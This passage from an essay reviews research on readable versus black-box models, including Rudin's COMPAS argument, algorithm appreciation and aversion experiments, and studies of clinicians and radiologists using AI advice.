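Rudin also rejects the belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs and a secret formula. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

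- is a man aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- has more than three prior offences.

Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is opaque because its supplier keeps it secret, not because it is too complex to read. The length of its input form also makes mistakes likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

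The stronger of Rudin's two policy proposals would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues restate the stronger proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer, and expect that black boxes would then rarely be used for those high-stakes decisions.

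One objection is that complex models often predict better, which Hong and colleagues accept in many cases. Nobody has written a short list of rules that predicts protein structures, for example. Rudin's claim is mainly about data in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Most hospital risk scores and many factory models use data of this kind. Epic's second sepsis model is less readable and more accurate than its first, but Epic changed more than the type of model. To find out how much the complexity contributed, someone would have to fit a readable model to the same new data. Rudin's weaker proposal would require suppliers to make that comparison, which seems a modest demand.

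Another objection is that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that a supplier may struggle to profit from a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin accepts both points. A third objection is that people may not make better decisions with a model they can read, which experiments can test.

### Preferring and abandoning algorithms

Experiments can measure trust with a questionnaire, reliance by how closely people's answers match the model's, and accuracy by how often those answers are right. These measures don't always change together. If an explanation persuades people to accept ten more correct recommendations and ten more wrong ones, they rely on the model more, and may well report more trust, but they are no more accurate.

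People do not start out hostile to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

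which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. In another experiment, with 403 participants, 88% preferred to stake a bonus on a statistical model's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred the model's to their own. None of them knew how the model worked, beyond a short description that called it sophisticated.

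Professionals behaved differently. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public the same estimates and forecasts to make. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This is weak support for the common complaint that experts resist models, because it rests on three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. The professionals also discounted human advice, so they were not resisting algorithms in particular.

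Attitudes change when people see a model make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants. Most participants forecast either how well business students would do or how US states rank by number of air passengers. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on a human forecaster (usually themselves). Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some how the human had performed, some both and some neither.

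The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in those about air passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both the model and the human forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen neither perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

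The size of this effect varied a lot. Calculated from the test statistics, the association between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study but only 0.12 to 0.23 in the three others that made the comparison, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was weakest for predictions about air passengers, where the model had the largest lead.

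Dietvorst and colleagues call this reaction algorithm aversion, a term many people now use for any reluctance to use a model. The reaction was a mistake in these studies because the model was better than the alternative, but identifying algorithm aversion in a workplace requires knowing how accurate both the model and the staff are.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then tried letting people change the model's answers. They asked 288 participants to predict school students' scores in a mathematics test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second study, with 816 participants, the limit on adjustments hardly mattered:

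| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In both studies, participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it. A third study found that people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more likely to choose the model again after learning how they had done.

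The researchers raised use of the model by 21 to 44 percentage points without disclosing anything more about how it worked. For a supplier that wants to protect its formula, letting users adjust the output may do more to win acceptance than an explanation would. But with a 2-percentile limit on adjustments, users could do almost nothing if the model were badly wrong about a student, so a token adjustment could also help a supplier win acceptance for a poor product.

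### The same formula, hidden or shown

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of openness. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear formula. The formula had either two inputs or eight, and both versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions.

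People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but their own estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people who had an eight-input model with the formula hidden. In the first experiment, those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second.

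The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced absurdly high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Judging from the test statistics, the gap was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Two later experiments support this. The gap disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and again when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

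This matters for vendor models because the two-input formula was simple enough to understand but was kept hidden. If secrecy alone put people off, participants who couldn't see the formula should have relied on the model less, and they didn't. But they had no supplier to suspect of hiding poor results, and in the first two experiments they had already seen the model's predictions and the real prices for ten apartments, which is more evidence than many hospitals get before they start using a model.

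Readable models may still be useful, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't conclude otherwise. They designed the misleading test case by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. A purchasing committee or an outside reviewer could inspect a vendor's model in the same way and warn users in plain words. The experiments also tested people who already had the model, so readable models might still have an advantage when an organisation decides what to buy.

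Post hoc explanations have had mixed results in helping people with the simpler task of predicting a model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted how a text-classifying model would classify new ones. None of the five explanation methods tested clearly helped, and participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

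### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these tests with health professionals examined whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen group also got image-based explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

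| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 percentage points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations did not remove the harm, but a reduction of more than half is still possible.

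Biased models lowered accuracy much more than good models raised it. At these rates, a model without explanations would lower accuracy overall if it were biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the figure would be about 33%, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital would gain more from finding the bias before switching the model on than from explaining each output afterwards. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

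Newer evidence on medical images supports the same conclusion. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map to explain it. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons saw the heat maps last, when they had had the most practice. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians said that they found heat maps easy to understand and trusted them. Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps.

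Some experiments do report that explanations improve decisions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate. But the researchers included only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice, even blind trust, would have improved their accuracy.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that participants who trusted the system more and found its explanations more useful were better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. These effects cancelled out, so trust did not improve results. Participants did perform better if they scored higher on an objective test of whether they knew which inputs mattered to the model. Actual understanding helped, but people can feel that they understand a model when they don't. Hong and colleagues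 cite research in which even data scientists often misused explanation tools and trusted the results too much.

### Radiologists who could check for themselves

An explanation is only one way to question an output. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months. The study covered more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had good published accuracy and gave no reasons for their results. In every department, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, which often differed from theirs.

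Only the radiologists who looked for lung cancer used the results regularly. Their tool circled each spot on a CT scan that it classed as a possible nodule (a small growth that may be cancer). When it circled something unexpected, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with earlier ones. Scrolling helped to distinguish a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another, who had moved from a hospital without such a tool, called the tool "mission-critical".

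In the breast cancer and bone age departments, radiologists mostly ignored the tool or accepted its answer without much thought. These tools were as opaque as the lung tool, so opacity can't explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues emphasise the lung radiologists' habit of questioning each result, and note that some types of image could be analysed more deeply than others. A CT scan has hundreds of slices to search, whereas an ordinary X-ray has much less to re-examine. The kind of answer may also matter, because a circle on a scan shows a radiologist where to look for evidence and an estimated bone age does not.

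The study covered one hospital, whose departments differed in staff and type of disease as well as in their tools. It recorded how radiologists used the results but not whether their final diagnoses were right. Still, toxicologists show a similar pattern when they compare a closed product's prediction with laboratory results for similar chemicals. In both cases, practitioners could check the model's output against other evidence.

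*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that developers should design medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it reaches a recommendation, because questioning the recommendation can improve their own judgement. The lung radiologists were able to question recommendations without that understanding, but doing so took them extra time on nearly every scan. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar instead propose clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists, in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Separate roles could save that time, but a hospital would need strong evidence that the AI performs well alone on the part it takes over.

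### From one session to months of use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and none followed people who used one tool for months. Some first impressions fade quickly. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told participants that the same predictions came from either a model or a human expert, and participants followed both equally. The researchers suggest that Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms because Logg's participants had no chance to judge the advice over many cases. Duke's nurses and the Hopkins clinicians likewise said they came to trust their sepsis models by watching them work.

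Experience in a laboratory is unusually informative. Dietvorst's participants often saw the correct answer seconds after each forecast, whereas a ward nurse may never learn whether a patient who left her care became septic. Without that feedback, people may use a tool for months and learn how often it interrupts them but little about how often it is right.

The advice in experiments is also better than many practitioners get. The models of apartments and students were accurate enough that participants would have done better by always following them. When a sepsis alert is correct 12% of the time, staff mainly need to pick out the few real cases. A session with a dozen forecasts is too short to cause alert fatigue, or to show whether explanations become more useful over months, as people learn which inputs tend to cause false alarms, or less useful, as people stop reading them.

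Algorithm aversion may be weaker at work than in the laboratory. Participants in the 2015 study had to choose either the model or a human for all remaining forecasts, usually without being able to adjust them. Clinicians can generally accept one alert and reject the next, which is closer to the adjustable models that most people chose. But participants risked a few dollars, while a doctor who follows a wrong output may have to defend that decision in court, which could make aversion stronger.

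Evidence from both settings suggests that people question a model better if they commit to their own judgement first, as the lung radiologists and the participants in the third apartment experiment did. A hospital could build this step into any tool that gives a second opinion, whether or not the supplier reveals the formula. It would not work for an alarm, which is meant to point out a patient nobody has thought about yet.
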